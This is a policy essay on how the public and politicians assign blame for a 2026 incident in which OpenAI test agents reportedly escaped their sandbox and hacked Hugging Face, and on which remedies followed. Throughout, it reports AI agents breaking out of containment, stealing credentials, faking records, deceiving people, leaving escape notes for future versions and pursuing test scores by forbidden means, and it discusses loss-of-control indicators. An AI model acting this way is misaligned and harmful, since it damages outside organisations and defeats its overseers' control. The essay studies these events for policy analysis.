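One survey asked about blame for incidents like those of July. After the first disclosures, YouGov asked the British public who should bear the most responsibility when AI systems under test get into other organisations' computers. Fifty-six percent chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14 percent the individual researchers or engineers, 8 percent the government or regulators, and 7 percent the company whose systems the AI had entered. About 14 percent didn't know.

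Almost everyone chose one of these answers, none of which was the AI itself, a malicious user or a foreign state. Somebody who thought the cause was misalignment or negligence would probably have chosen the company in either case. The survey therefore shows whom Britons want to hold responsible, but not what they think went wrong. Some may have chosen the company simply because they dislike the industry. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the large AI companies.

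When YouGov asked what rules would help to prevent such incidents, 64 percent of respondents wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, and 61 percent wanted stricter government regulation of testing. Independent audits before release had the support of 42 percent, and voluntary codes only 24 percent. YouGov's summary breaks down the answers about blame by age, which made little difference, but not by party.

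No major American poll appears to have asked who or what caused the Hugging Face attack. Pollsters mostly asked about AI in general, and their results are only indirect evidence of how each party would explain an incident. Between 25 and 27 July, days after OpenAI's admission, YouGov surveyed 1,559 American adults for *The Economist*. It found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

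The incidents don't seem to have made people much more afraid of losing control of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October, reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 62 percent of voters said AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. Roughly the same share had said so in August 2025, before any of the main incidents. Many people may have taken the July attack as confirming what they already believed.

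Fear that AI could destroy humanity is also fairly evenly spread between left and right. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September and grouped them by their 2024 presidential vote. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Voters on the left were more likely to call the risk significant, at 26 percent compared with 17 percent on the right.

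### How much a voter's party predicts

Partisan sorting happens when people's opinions on an issue come to match their party. If opinions about the causes of AI incidents had sorted this way, a person's vote would suggest which explanation they believed. American opinion on AI was not close to this before July. In June, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Republicans, Democrats and independents saw almost equal risks to society from AI. A December 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, described in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, found that most voters in both parties thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

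Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which compares surveys from late 2024 and August 2026, provides better evidence of sorting by party. In the first survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the second, the two parties' figures had almost exactly reversed. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46 percent, so the total alone would not have shown the shift.

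The table puts these surveys beside a question on which the parties really are divided, taken from the same YouGov poll for *The Economist*.

| Opinion, and date of poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (June 2026) | 85% | 84% | 1 | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Technology companies have too much influence over AI policy (December 2025) | 81% | 74% | 7 | Common Dreams |
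| AI is advancing too quickly (July 2026) | 68% | 56% | 12 | YouGov |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest (August 2026) | 44% | 56% | 12 | Rutgers University |
| AI development should pause (September 2026, by 2024 vote) | 58% | 44% | 14 | The Blaze |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly (October 2026) | 80% | 61% | 19 | CNA |
| Defence spending should rise to $1.14 trillion (July 2026) | 11% | 65% | 54 | YouGov |

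Democrats and Republicans differ much less on AI than on defence spending, where they lean in opposite directions. On most of the AI questions, majorities of both parties take the same side. For example, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans want stricter regulation of AI.

Republicans often disagree with each other about AI more than they disagree with Democrats. Voters on the right split 44 to 40 on whether development should pause or continue, while those on the left favoured a pause by 58 to 28. A third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough.

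The party gaps are widest on questions that mention a pause or regulation, and almost disappear on those that mention only risk. Americans may therefore agree that AI is dangerous but divide by party over what the government should do. The questions are worded too differently for the table to show a trend over time.

The reversal in the Rutgers surveys may reflect which party held the presidency. The president's party was the more confident both in late 2024, under Joe Biden, and in August 2026, under Donald Trump. If people were mainly expressing trust in the government that oversees AI, the figures would reverse again under the next Democratic president. Party would then affect people's confidence without Democrats and Republicans having a lasting disagreement about the technology itself.

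Party also seems to affect what people think of particular companies. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that the gap was 12 points by May 2026. Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, had a gap of one point in the same survey (Axios, 2026). Both measurements predate the July disclosures, so they show partisan attitudes before the news, not reactions to it.

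Republicans may be especially receptive to claims that an outsider caused an AI incident. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, found in May that 83 percent of 750 Republican voters were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could exploit advanced AI. The question combined the misuse and foreign adversary explanations, and the poll included no Democrats, who might have been just as worried. More than three quarters of the same Republicans supported a proposal for the government to test advanced AI for national security risks before release, so they evidently didn't see it as a Democratic idea.

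A story about misalignment also seems able to appeal to both conservatives and liberals. In July and August, the research firm Engagious played messages on AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one argument for safety rules worked with all four groups. It began with familiar complaints about jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model escaping its sandbox, hacking others and deceiving people. However, focus groups are small, and an argument that does well in one may do worse once opponents answer it on television.

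### Politicians name a culprit before a cause

Two weeks after OpenAI's admission, figures on both the American right and left complained about the Trump administration's ties to AI companies. The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue* quotes Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, who blamed "too cozy a relationship" between AI companies and government staff. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, said Trump had been absent because he thought the billionaires who own AI companies were on his side. Technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied political committee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million of it in 2025.

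Bannon and Wyden were explaining why the government had done so little, not why the agents attacked. Both named a culprit without choosing between misalignment, negligence and a software fault, which probably made it easier for them to agree. The claim that the companies have too much power is compatible with any of these explanations, and voters can believe it without understanding how AI is trained.

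The White House did not offer a rival account of the attack in its first response. The Straits Times reported that officials were following events and that Trump was considering ways to control the technology. By October, according to CNA, an official answered questions about the president's record by pointing to a new task force meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the world". When reporters ask Trump why the government hasn't limited AI, he often replies that American companies would fall behind China. His reply resembles the foreign adversary frame because it presents China as the main danger, but he doesn't accuse China of causing anything. He could make the same argument against rules whatever had caused the July attack.

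State attorneys general have been more willing to name a cause, and they don't divide neatly by party. California's Rob Bonta, a Democrat, blames OpenAI's company culture and rejects talk of rogue AI. Florida's Republican attorney general has sued OpenAI over the dangers of ChatGPT, partly for negligence. The two suits concern different harms, but both attorneys general treat the company as the wrongdoer. This puts Florida closer to California than to the Republican White House, which has relied on voluntary commitments from the industry.

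McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes "an unlikely coalition" that wants AI companies to be legally responsible for what their systems do. Such a coalition can hold together while its members disagree about the cause of an incident, at least until they have to write a law.

Democrats are also divided, though more often between voters and leaders. In the Demand Progress poll, 56 percent of Democratic voters wanted their leaders in Congress to stop Republicans from blocking state AI laws. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, avoided taking a position that week. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. An NBC News poll in early March, described in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), found that 20 percent of voters thought Republicans were better at handling it, 19 percent chose Democrats, and a third thought neither was doing a good job. The Republican pollster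 Bill McInturff called the issue "up for grabs", which gives each party a reason to compete for it.

### The suspicion that it was all publicity

The sharpest argument about the July attack was among people who already distrusted AI companies. One group fears a catastrophe and took the attack as evidence that developers can't control what they build. The other worries more about corporate power and sees talk of uncontrollable machines as marketing.

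Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, posted on the social network Bluesky about an agent that had left escape instructions for future versions of itself. Some replied that the story was a marketing pitch from a company that depends on investors. Others objected that software has no intentions, so the only intent came from the prompt. A third group thought the model was merely repeating the hacker stories and science fiction in its training data.

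Newton answers that each reply encourages people to stop thinking. He argues that if science fiction in the training data can make a model behave like a villain, that is a reason to worry more. He accepts that treating models as people can excuse the humans who built them, but thinks a laboratory can be responsible for a model it doesn't fully control. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which his critics may hold against him. His sample of hostile replies can't show how common these views are.

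The claim that OpenAI invented or staged the attack is not credible. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible, and outside investigators later read the agents' messages. The weaker claim, that OpenAI used a real failure to advertise itself, deserves more attention. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that the first announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought it suspiciously flattering to both companies, since OpenAI could show off a frightening ability while appearing responsible.

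The sceptics had some reason to be suspicious. In June, news reports claimed that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. Security analysts mocked the idea that it had hacked the National Security Agency, because a model can't reach computers with no outside connection.

OpenAI's later conduct fits the publicity theory badly. A company that wanted attention for its dangerous models would have had little reason to wait a month before telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach or, if California's allegation is right, to leave dozens of other losses of control undisclosed. OpenAI could still have publicised an impressive incident and kept quiet about embarrassing ones, and a polished announcement is consistent with that. But the July disclosure did the company serious harm, leading to subpoenas, lawsuits and a paused training programme.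 Johannes Klingebiel, the media researcher who criticised the "rogue" language, thinks the industry's boasts about dangerous products have helped create the backlash against it.

Someone can suspect a publicity motive and still think the attack was harmful. Hutchins also calls OpenAI "completely reckless" for weakening its models' safeguards, running them in poor sandboxes and failing to watch them closely. On those points he agrees with many people who fear a catastrophe.

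The division among AI's critics doesn't follow party lines. Distrust of large technology companies is common among Republicans as well as Democrats, and Bannon's complaint about corporate influence could have come from the left. The division could still help the companies, because legislators who hear some critics call the danger an emergency and others call it a sales pitch have an easy excuse to wait.

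### Signs that sorting had hardened

The most direct test would be to ask a national sample of Americans what caused a particular incident, offer all five explanations and repeat the question over several months. If most Republicans came to blame a foreign adversary or a malicious user while most Democrats came to blame negligence, and the gap approached the 54 points on defence spending, party would be deciding whom people blame. If the gap were 12 or 15 points, party would be only one influence among several.

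Researchers could also test whether people blame whomever their party's politicians blame. They might take the bank story from Carro and Lagnado, leave the cause uncertain, and add a statement from a Republican or Democratic politician who blames the user or the developer. If the same statement persuaded Republicans only when a Republican made it, the speaker's party would explain the effect. The experiment would also include rival spokespeople, which the original lacked.

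Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, which makes the two companies a natural comparison. People who judged by the facts would explain similar incidents in similar ways, but if party decided blame, Republicans would tend to excuse OpenAI and condemn Anthropic, and Democrats would do the reverse. Wyden's remarks hint faintly at this. Just after Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations, he accused the administration of knocking down the company's "basic protections". However, he meant limits on how customers use the models, which had nothing to do with those tests.

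Among politicians, the clearest sign that party decides blame would be Republicans no longer disagreeing with each other. Florida might drop its case, or Bannon might adopt the White House's argument about China, while Democratic officials continued to sue. A more serious sign would be a dispute over who carried out an attack. So far, Americans of both parties have generally accepted that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, partly because OpenAI admitted it. If a company denied the next attack and one party's voters believed it despite matching logs, even good forensic evidence would no longer settle who had done it.

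## Whether the accepted cause decides the remedy

Legislators had drafted several of the measures proposed since July 2026 before the public knew about any attack. People fight over the cause of an AI incident because they expect the accepted cause to decide the policy. If they are right, the measures should depend on what their sponsors think went wrong that July, but those drafted earlier may not.

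### The kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it after certain incidents. The sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), but the attack can't have inspired the bill, because the text they published is dated 13 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that this was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models.

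The sponsors also presented the bill as an answer to June's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which they considered an awkward way to shut down models with dangerous hacking abilities. In June the fear was that people might misuse a powerful tool, whereas in July agents had attacked without orders. Among the bill's other supporters, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster, and Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, calls the bill a step towards addressing the risk of human extinction.

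The bill's definitions are narrower than these arguments. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That would bring the dispute over the word "rogue" into court, because OpenAI could argue that its agents pursued the goal it had set, a high score, by means it hadn't intended. Another provision covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. If ten of the eleven patients in the invented hospital case had died, that provision could apply whether the cause was misalignment or a faulty update.

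The bill was drafted before the attack its sponsors cite, and might not even cover it. The bill applies to companies that offer their systems to others, but the main model in the attack was unreleased and still being tested. It also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that nobody controlled agents that had reached the public internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable defence.

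By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. His fellow Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post in the House, which should help him if he has to try again.

### Remedies prepared in advance

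The political scientist John Kingdon offered a rival explanation of how governments choose remedies in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent processes, or "streams". In one, people notice problems, often because of a disaster. In another, specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone powerful takes an interest. In the third, politics changes through elections and shifts in the public mood.

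A disaster or an election occasionally creates a short period in which action is possible, which Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates who have a proposal ready then present it as the solution to whatever opened the window. In one of his examples, supporters of federal aid for urban mass transit promoted the same remedy first for traffic congestion, then for pollution, and then for the energy shortage.

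Much of the American response to the July attack fits this account. CNAS notes that Moran had introduced another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of the most advanced models, grew out of a draft its sponsors had released in June. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 even earlier, in February 2025. His original text would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given developers of certified systems a defence against lawsuits over injury or damage. Outside certification now looks like a remedy for corporate negligence, but McNerney originally paired it with protection from some of the lawsuits that negligence leads to.

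The clearest example came in November and did not involve escaped agents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal over links between the chip company Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset strengthened the push to limit chip exports. Members of both parties tried to add language from four existing bills to the annual defence bill, and House leaders from both parties supported adding chip restrictions. The bills' supporters already wanted the restrictions, and the scandal made them easier to pass.

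Officials can also apply an existing power to a new problem. The June order against Anthropic's models used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, to address a fear of misuse. This is some evidence that the powers available can matter more than the cause in deciding the remedy.

### The FTC chairman's account of the cause

The inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is better evidence that the accepted cause matters. In The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects accounts of the incidents in which agents "break loose" with desires of their own, and argues that reviews of the agents' records show them carrying out instructions. He thinks that if a tool does what somebody tells it to do, the law should deal with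 that person or company.

Ferguson had reached the opposite conclusion about a toolmaker two years earlier. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls his dissent in a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that the FTC was stretching its authority by penalising a developer because other people could use its product to deceive. He later wanted to hold a developer liable under the same statute because he thought the developer itself had given the orders.

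The comparison is imperfect because agents had broken into real systems in 2026 and the FTC had much less evidence of injury in the Rytr case. By the autumn the administration also wanted to appear tough on AI companies, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Still, Ferguson's view of the cause seems to have influenced whom he pursued more than how he did it, since he relied on the consumer protection powers his agency already had. In April he had told a Senate committee that the FTC should not become a "general all-purpose AI regulator", according to Hughes (2026) in *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*.

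The facts of the Hugging Face attack don't support Ferguson's account, because the agents went beyond their instructions. An official can evidently act forcefully on a mistaken explanation, particularly if it suits his other views. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that Ferguson suspects AI companies of frightening the public so that lawmakers will pass rules that keep out smaller competitors. That suspicion would give him a reason to dislike stories about machines beyond anyone's control.

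It isn't clear that the July attack prompted the inquiry. Walker reported on 30 September that the inquiry had been under way for weeks and had begun before OpenAI's admission, which came ten weeks before that report. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had announced no enforcement action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

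### The White House accord and the companies' pauses

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, in which the companies promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and to make sure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Safety advocates would recognise the promises as the language of misalignment and would expect limits on training instead.

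The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method. Walker says the companies were already doing much the same. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an order Trump had already issued in June, which set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities. So the government still preferred voluntary measures, even as its description of the problem moved closer to that of safety advocates.

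The White House went further after a later incident. According to Curi, its new Super Intelligence Force responded in October to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by requiring all AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair the damage. The force, which Ferguson co-chairs, is also due to report around the start of February 2027 on the risks and opportunities of AI.

The companies' pauses followed their diagnoses more closely. Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on the day it began to search its records. It did not yet know the cause, but any plausible explanation involved those tests. OpenAI tightened its testing environment and accepted that this would slow its research, a natural response to a containment fault. In late September it stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in safety tests, which suggests that OpenAI saw a problem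 in the model itself. A developer's staff both diagnose and repair the problem, so they have less need than a legislator for a proposal prepared earlier.

Thousands of people had already called for a pause in March 2023, when they signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The companies' pauses were much narrower, and because they were voluntary, each company could decide when to end its own.

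### What the order of events can't prove

The date on the kill switch bill shows that the attack didn't inspire the idea, but the attack may still have helped the bill progress. Without the attack, Lieu might have introduced the bill that week anyway, waited a year, or found no Republican partner. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he tells CNBC on 6 August that continuing hacks by AI agents make the bill more urgent.

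The two explanations are also compatible. Dozens of proposals may be ready when there is a chance to legislate, and the accepted cause may decide which of them pass. A fair test would compare how far each proposal advanced after July with how well it fitted the explanation most legislators believed. There is too little to compare yet. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists pending federal bills and plans that cover reporting, audits, liability, security standards and bans on superintelligence, but Congress hasn't yet chosen among them.

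The November elections will make such a test harder. Democrats won majorities in both houses, and an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters gave AI and data centres a lot of weight when they chose a candidate. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the change of control may have contributed more than anything that happened in July. Kingdon's theory allows for this, but that flexibility makes it hard to refute, because a supporter can nearly always find a policy window and an earlier draft of the law.

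Events do seem to influence the details of proposals. Campaigners had called for a ban on superintelligence before 2026. In late September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it, and their criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. That criterion looks like a response to the summer's incidents. Both versions of the bill are in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

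Some members of Congress expect an incident's cause to affect the response. More than two dozen representatives have joined a new AI caucus that intends to assess the causes of incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Moran, one of the caucus's three leaders, already has two remedies before the House.

### Measures that fit several causes

Some measures would be useful under almost any explanation, while others make sense only if people accept a particular one.

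| Measure | Causes it would address | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | All five | It works only after somebody notices the problem |
| Outside audits | Misalignment, negligence, faults | Little effect on determined users or foreign services |
| Strict liability for developers | Misalignment, negligence, faults, perhaps some misuse | No company could pay for the largest harms |
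| Secure testing | Misalignment, negligence, faults | No protection once a product is in ordinary use |
| User identity checks | Misuse | No effect on agents that act without orders |
| Export controls | Foreign adversary | No effect on accidents at domestic companies |
| Limits on training | Misalignment | Hard to justify if people blame a user or a setting |

Some remedies don't depend on knowing the cause. A company can report an incident before anyone knows why it happened, and the report may supply the evidence that establishes the cause. A sealed test network keeps an agent from getting out whether it is looking for answers to the test or for clues about how the test is scored.

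A bill's title is a poor guide to the cause it addresses. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write rules for the secure use of agents, with several layers of protection. Someone who blamed an incident on a configuration fault would propose much the same rules.

The division isn't absolute. Limits on training would also deny criminals more powerful tools, but legislators who blamed criminals would probably restrict access to models first. Limits on training also provoke the argument about foreign rivals. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Lieu and the Republican Brett Guthrie both support a kill switch but reject a slowdown, which Guthrie thinks would leave the United States behind China.

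The argument over the cause matters less when the same measure fits several causes. If Congress would require incident reports whether it blamed OpenAI's managers or its models, safety advocates could get the law even if they lost that argument. Companies would also gain less by promoting an explanation that suits them.

Drafters still have to define which events count, and their definition may assume a particular cause. The kill switch bill requires reports but excludes testing, which could leave out most of the incidents disclosed in 2026.

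No measure that fits several causes limits the power of the models a company may train, or requires the company to find out why its agents cheat before it trains the next model. Many who blame misalignment expect stronger agents to eventually defeat any test environment. If they are right, secure testing only delays the failure. Kingdon observed that a policy window often closes once people feel they have dealt with the problem, so passing the easier measures could even make the harder ones less likely to pass.

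## Whether safety advocates could win the argument over causes, and how they could prepare

Whether safety advocates could win the argument depends on what they count as winning. They could mean that the public accepts misalignment as a cause of a serious incident, or that the officials who run inquiries, bring lawsuits and draft rules accept it. They could also mean that policy changes in the way they want, whatever anyone believes about the cause. For example, they could get a law on incident reporting and still lose the argument about why agents attack.

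One of these can happen without the others. Most American voters feared losing control of AI well before July 2026, but Congress passed no law in response. The FTC's chairman rejects talk of agents with desires of their own, but his agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Advocates would also be unwise to insist that misalignment was the only cause, because they would then have to explain away the alerts that OpenAI's staff received.

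### Reasons for hope

Researchers and policy analysts had warned of this kind of event for years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The law professor Klonick, a critic, concedes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the safety community "can plausibly claim vindication". But a general warning that agents will one day break out of a test fits careless companies nearly as well as misaligned models. Advocates could more usefully predict that agents limited to one method will use forbidden ones when that method fails, even after recognising that the target is real.

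Many of the people worried about AI also build it. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Scott Alexander lists the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the signatories in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. They are hard to dismiss as outsiders, but signing the letter doesn't commit them to any particular explanation of the July attack.

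OpenAI's admissions probably helped more than anything an advocate said. According to Alexander, Sam Altman told an interviewer that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the company had paused training. Advocates can't count on similar candour next time, because OpenAI's disclosures have since become evidence in lawsuits against it.

The story is also easy to tell. Common Dreams quoted Peter Wildeford as saying, "No one has to misuse an AI for the AI to cause harm." The August post *What Makes a Warning Shot?* asks why this incident got attention when others hadn't. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, but the attack drew little reaction in Washington. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a test version of Mythos had escaped its sandbox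 and posted on public web pages, but the disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document.

The post's answer is that July made a good story and that companies with authority told officials it mattered. That is plausible, but the comparison involves only a few cases, which also differ in substance. A person directed the Mexican attacks, and the Mythos escape had no comparable victim.

### Reasons for doubt

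Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, says all the money is on the side of no regulation. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) partly supports this. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September than in any earlier quarter, and their own filings add up to about $5.8 million.

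But his claim is wrong about elections. Public First, which supports candidates who favour stricter AI rules, spent more than $63 million on the November midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of those 48 were in safe seats.

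Advocates face a bigger obstacle in Congress, where a bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, so opponents can stop it at any of these stages. The source of the money is also awkward, because a sceptic could see the contest as one developer's money against another's. Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei helped to fund Public First, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future.

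Advocates also have very little evidence of their own in the first days. On 23 July Brockman avoided journalists' questions about the attack because OpenAI was still investigating. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) shows that even people in the industry had to ask OpenAI how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Anyone who blamed misalignment that week relied mostly on a short announcement from the company they were criticising.

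Rival explanations are easier to act on. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) concluded that hospitals, banks and utilities need better defences, which they can start buying immediately. Within a week of OpenAI's admission, Nvidia had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort. Altman was in Washington the same week to push for a fast rollout of his company's latest model. If the problem is weak defences, giving defenders stronger models looks like a solution, but many safety advocates want nearly the opposite.

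Klonick accuses both OpenAI and its most alarmed critics of hype. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the industry's boasts and so advertises its products. In her view, fear of an all-powerful machine leads Congress toward kill switches, when the real problem was that "someone left the door open". She was writing on 29 July, before OpenAI published its technical report, and her explanation is too simple, because the agents found a new way out within days of a repair. But she has a point about advocates who repeat a company's superlatives.

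The attack also did little damage, which people can take as either reassurance or a warning. Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for treating the mild outcome as a reason to worry less, and compares this to judging a hurricane by its first clouds. The essayist Gwern, in a passage quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who doesn't already fear the larger danger will see the attack as a bug that engineers fixed.

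Advocates have a reasonable chance of getting misalignment accepted as one cause of an incident if no human directed it and the developer says so. The July attack met both conditions, and outsiders got to read the transcripts. Advocates' chances would be much worse if the developer denied everything, a suspicious person appeared in the logs, or people had died and every lawyer was advising silence. Modest policy changes are more likely than success in persuading people, because legislators can vote for them for other reasons. Limits on training are the least likely, since officials would have to accept both that misalignment was a cause and that a slowdown should follow.

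### The 2023 drone story

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone in a simulation. The drone earned points by destroying missile sites, but its human operator sometimes forbade a strike, so it killed the operator. When the trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

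The story illustrated misalignment clearly, and its source seemed authoritative. Channel 4 reports that a Vice article about it drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. A day later, Hamilton withdrew the claim. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* reports that he said he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the Air Force had run no such simulation.

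Hamilton then defended the story's point in a correction quoted in PC Gamer's *A US Air Force AI drone simulation*, saying the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome". That may be true, but people had shared the story because they thought it had happened. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that a story is "far, far harder to retract" than to publish. He also noticed that people who distrusted the military still believed it could have happened, though he doubted it himself.

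The episode immediately turned a discussion of how AI systems exploit their scoring into one about whether a colonel had made something up. Nobody seems to have measured whether it also made people less willing to believe later reports, so its lasting effect is uncertain. A true example was available that was much less frightening but that nobody has had to retract. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop about a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it could never lose.

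### Saying in advance what would count

Advocates could avoid some of Hamilton's trouble by publishing, before the next incident, what evidence would persuade them that misalignment was or wasn't a cause. *Preparing for a warning shot* compares this to making commitments behind a partial veil of ignorance, when people don't yet know which side a rule will favour. The list might look like this, with the replay tests taken from Anthropic's work on its own incidents.

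| Question | Evidence for misalignment | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What were the agent's instructions? | Clear and accurate limits, which it broke | No limits, or false statements about its situation |
| Did a person direct the harmful act? | No, or the person asked for something much milder | Yes, and the agent did as it was told |
| What happens when researchers replay the event? | The agent does it again under ordinary instructions | The behaviour disappears once they correct the faulty setting |
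| Would simpler software have done the same? | No, the agent worked out this method itself | Yes, any program with those permissions would have |

An existing scheme shows how such criteria could help officials too. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and grades the overall situation from level 0 to level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology, which employs all three, had run two simulated crises and found a gap in understanding of what losing control of an AI system would involve. Verma explains in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. She doesn't expect officials to master the technical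 details, but wants them to know which questions to ask. A number on a familiar scale would reach more of them than a paragraph in a 244-page document.

The next event may not fit the scale. The Hugging Face attack is hard to place even on this one. It began in a controlled test, and level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. But the agents also stole credentials, faked records and measurably harmed a real company, which sounds like level 4. Anyone who wanted to play down the attack could choose the lower level. Advocates should therefore try their criteria on past incidents before publishing them, and ideally let somebody else do the rating.

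### Getting evidence and having a bill ready

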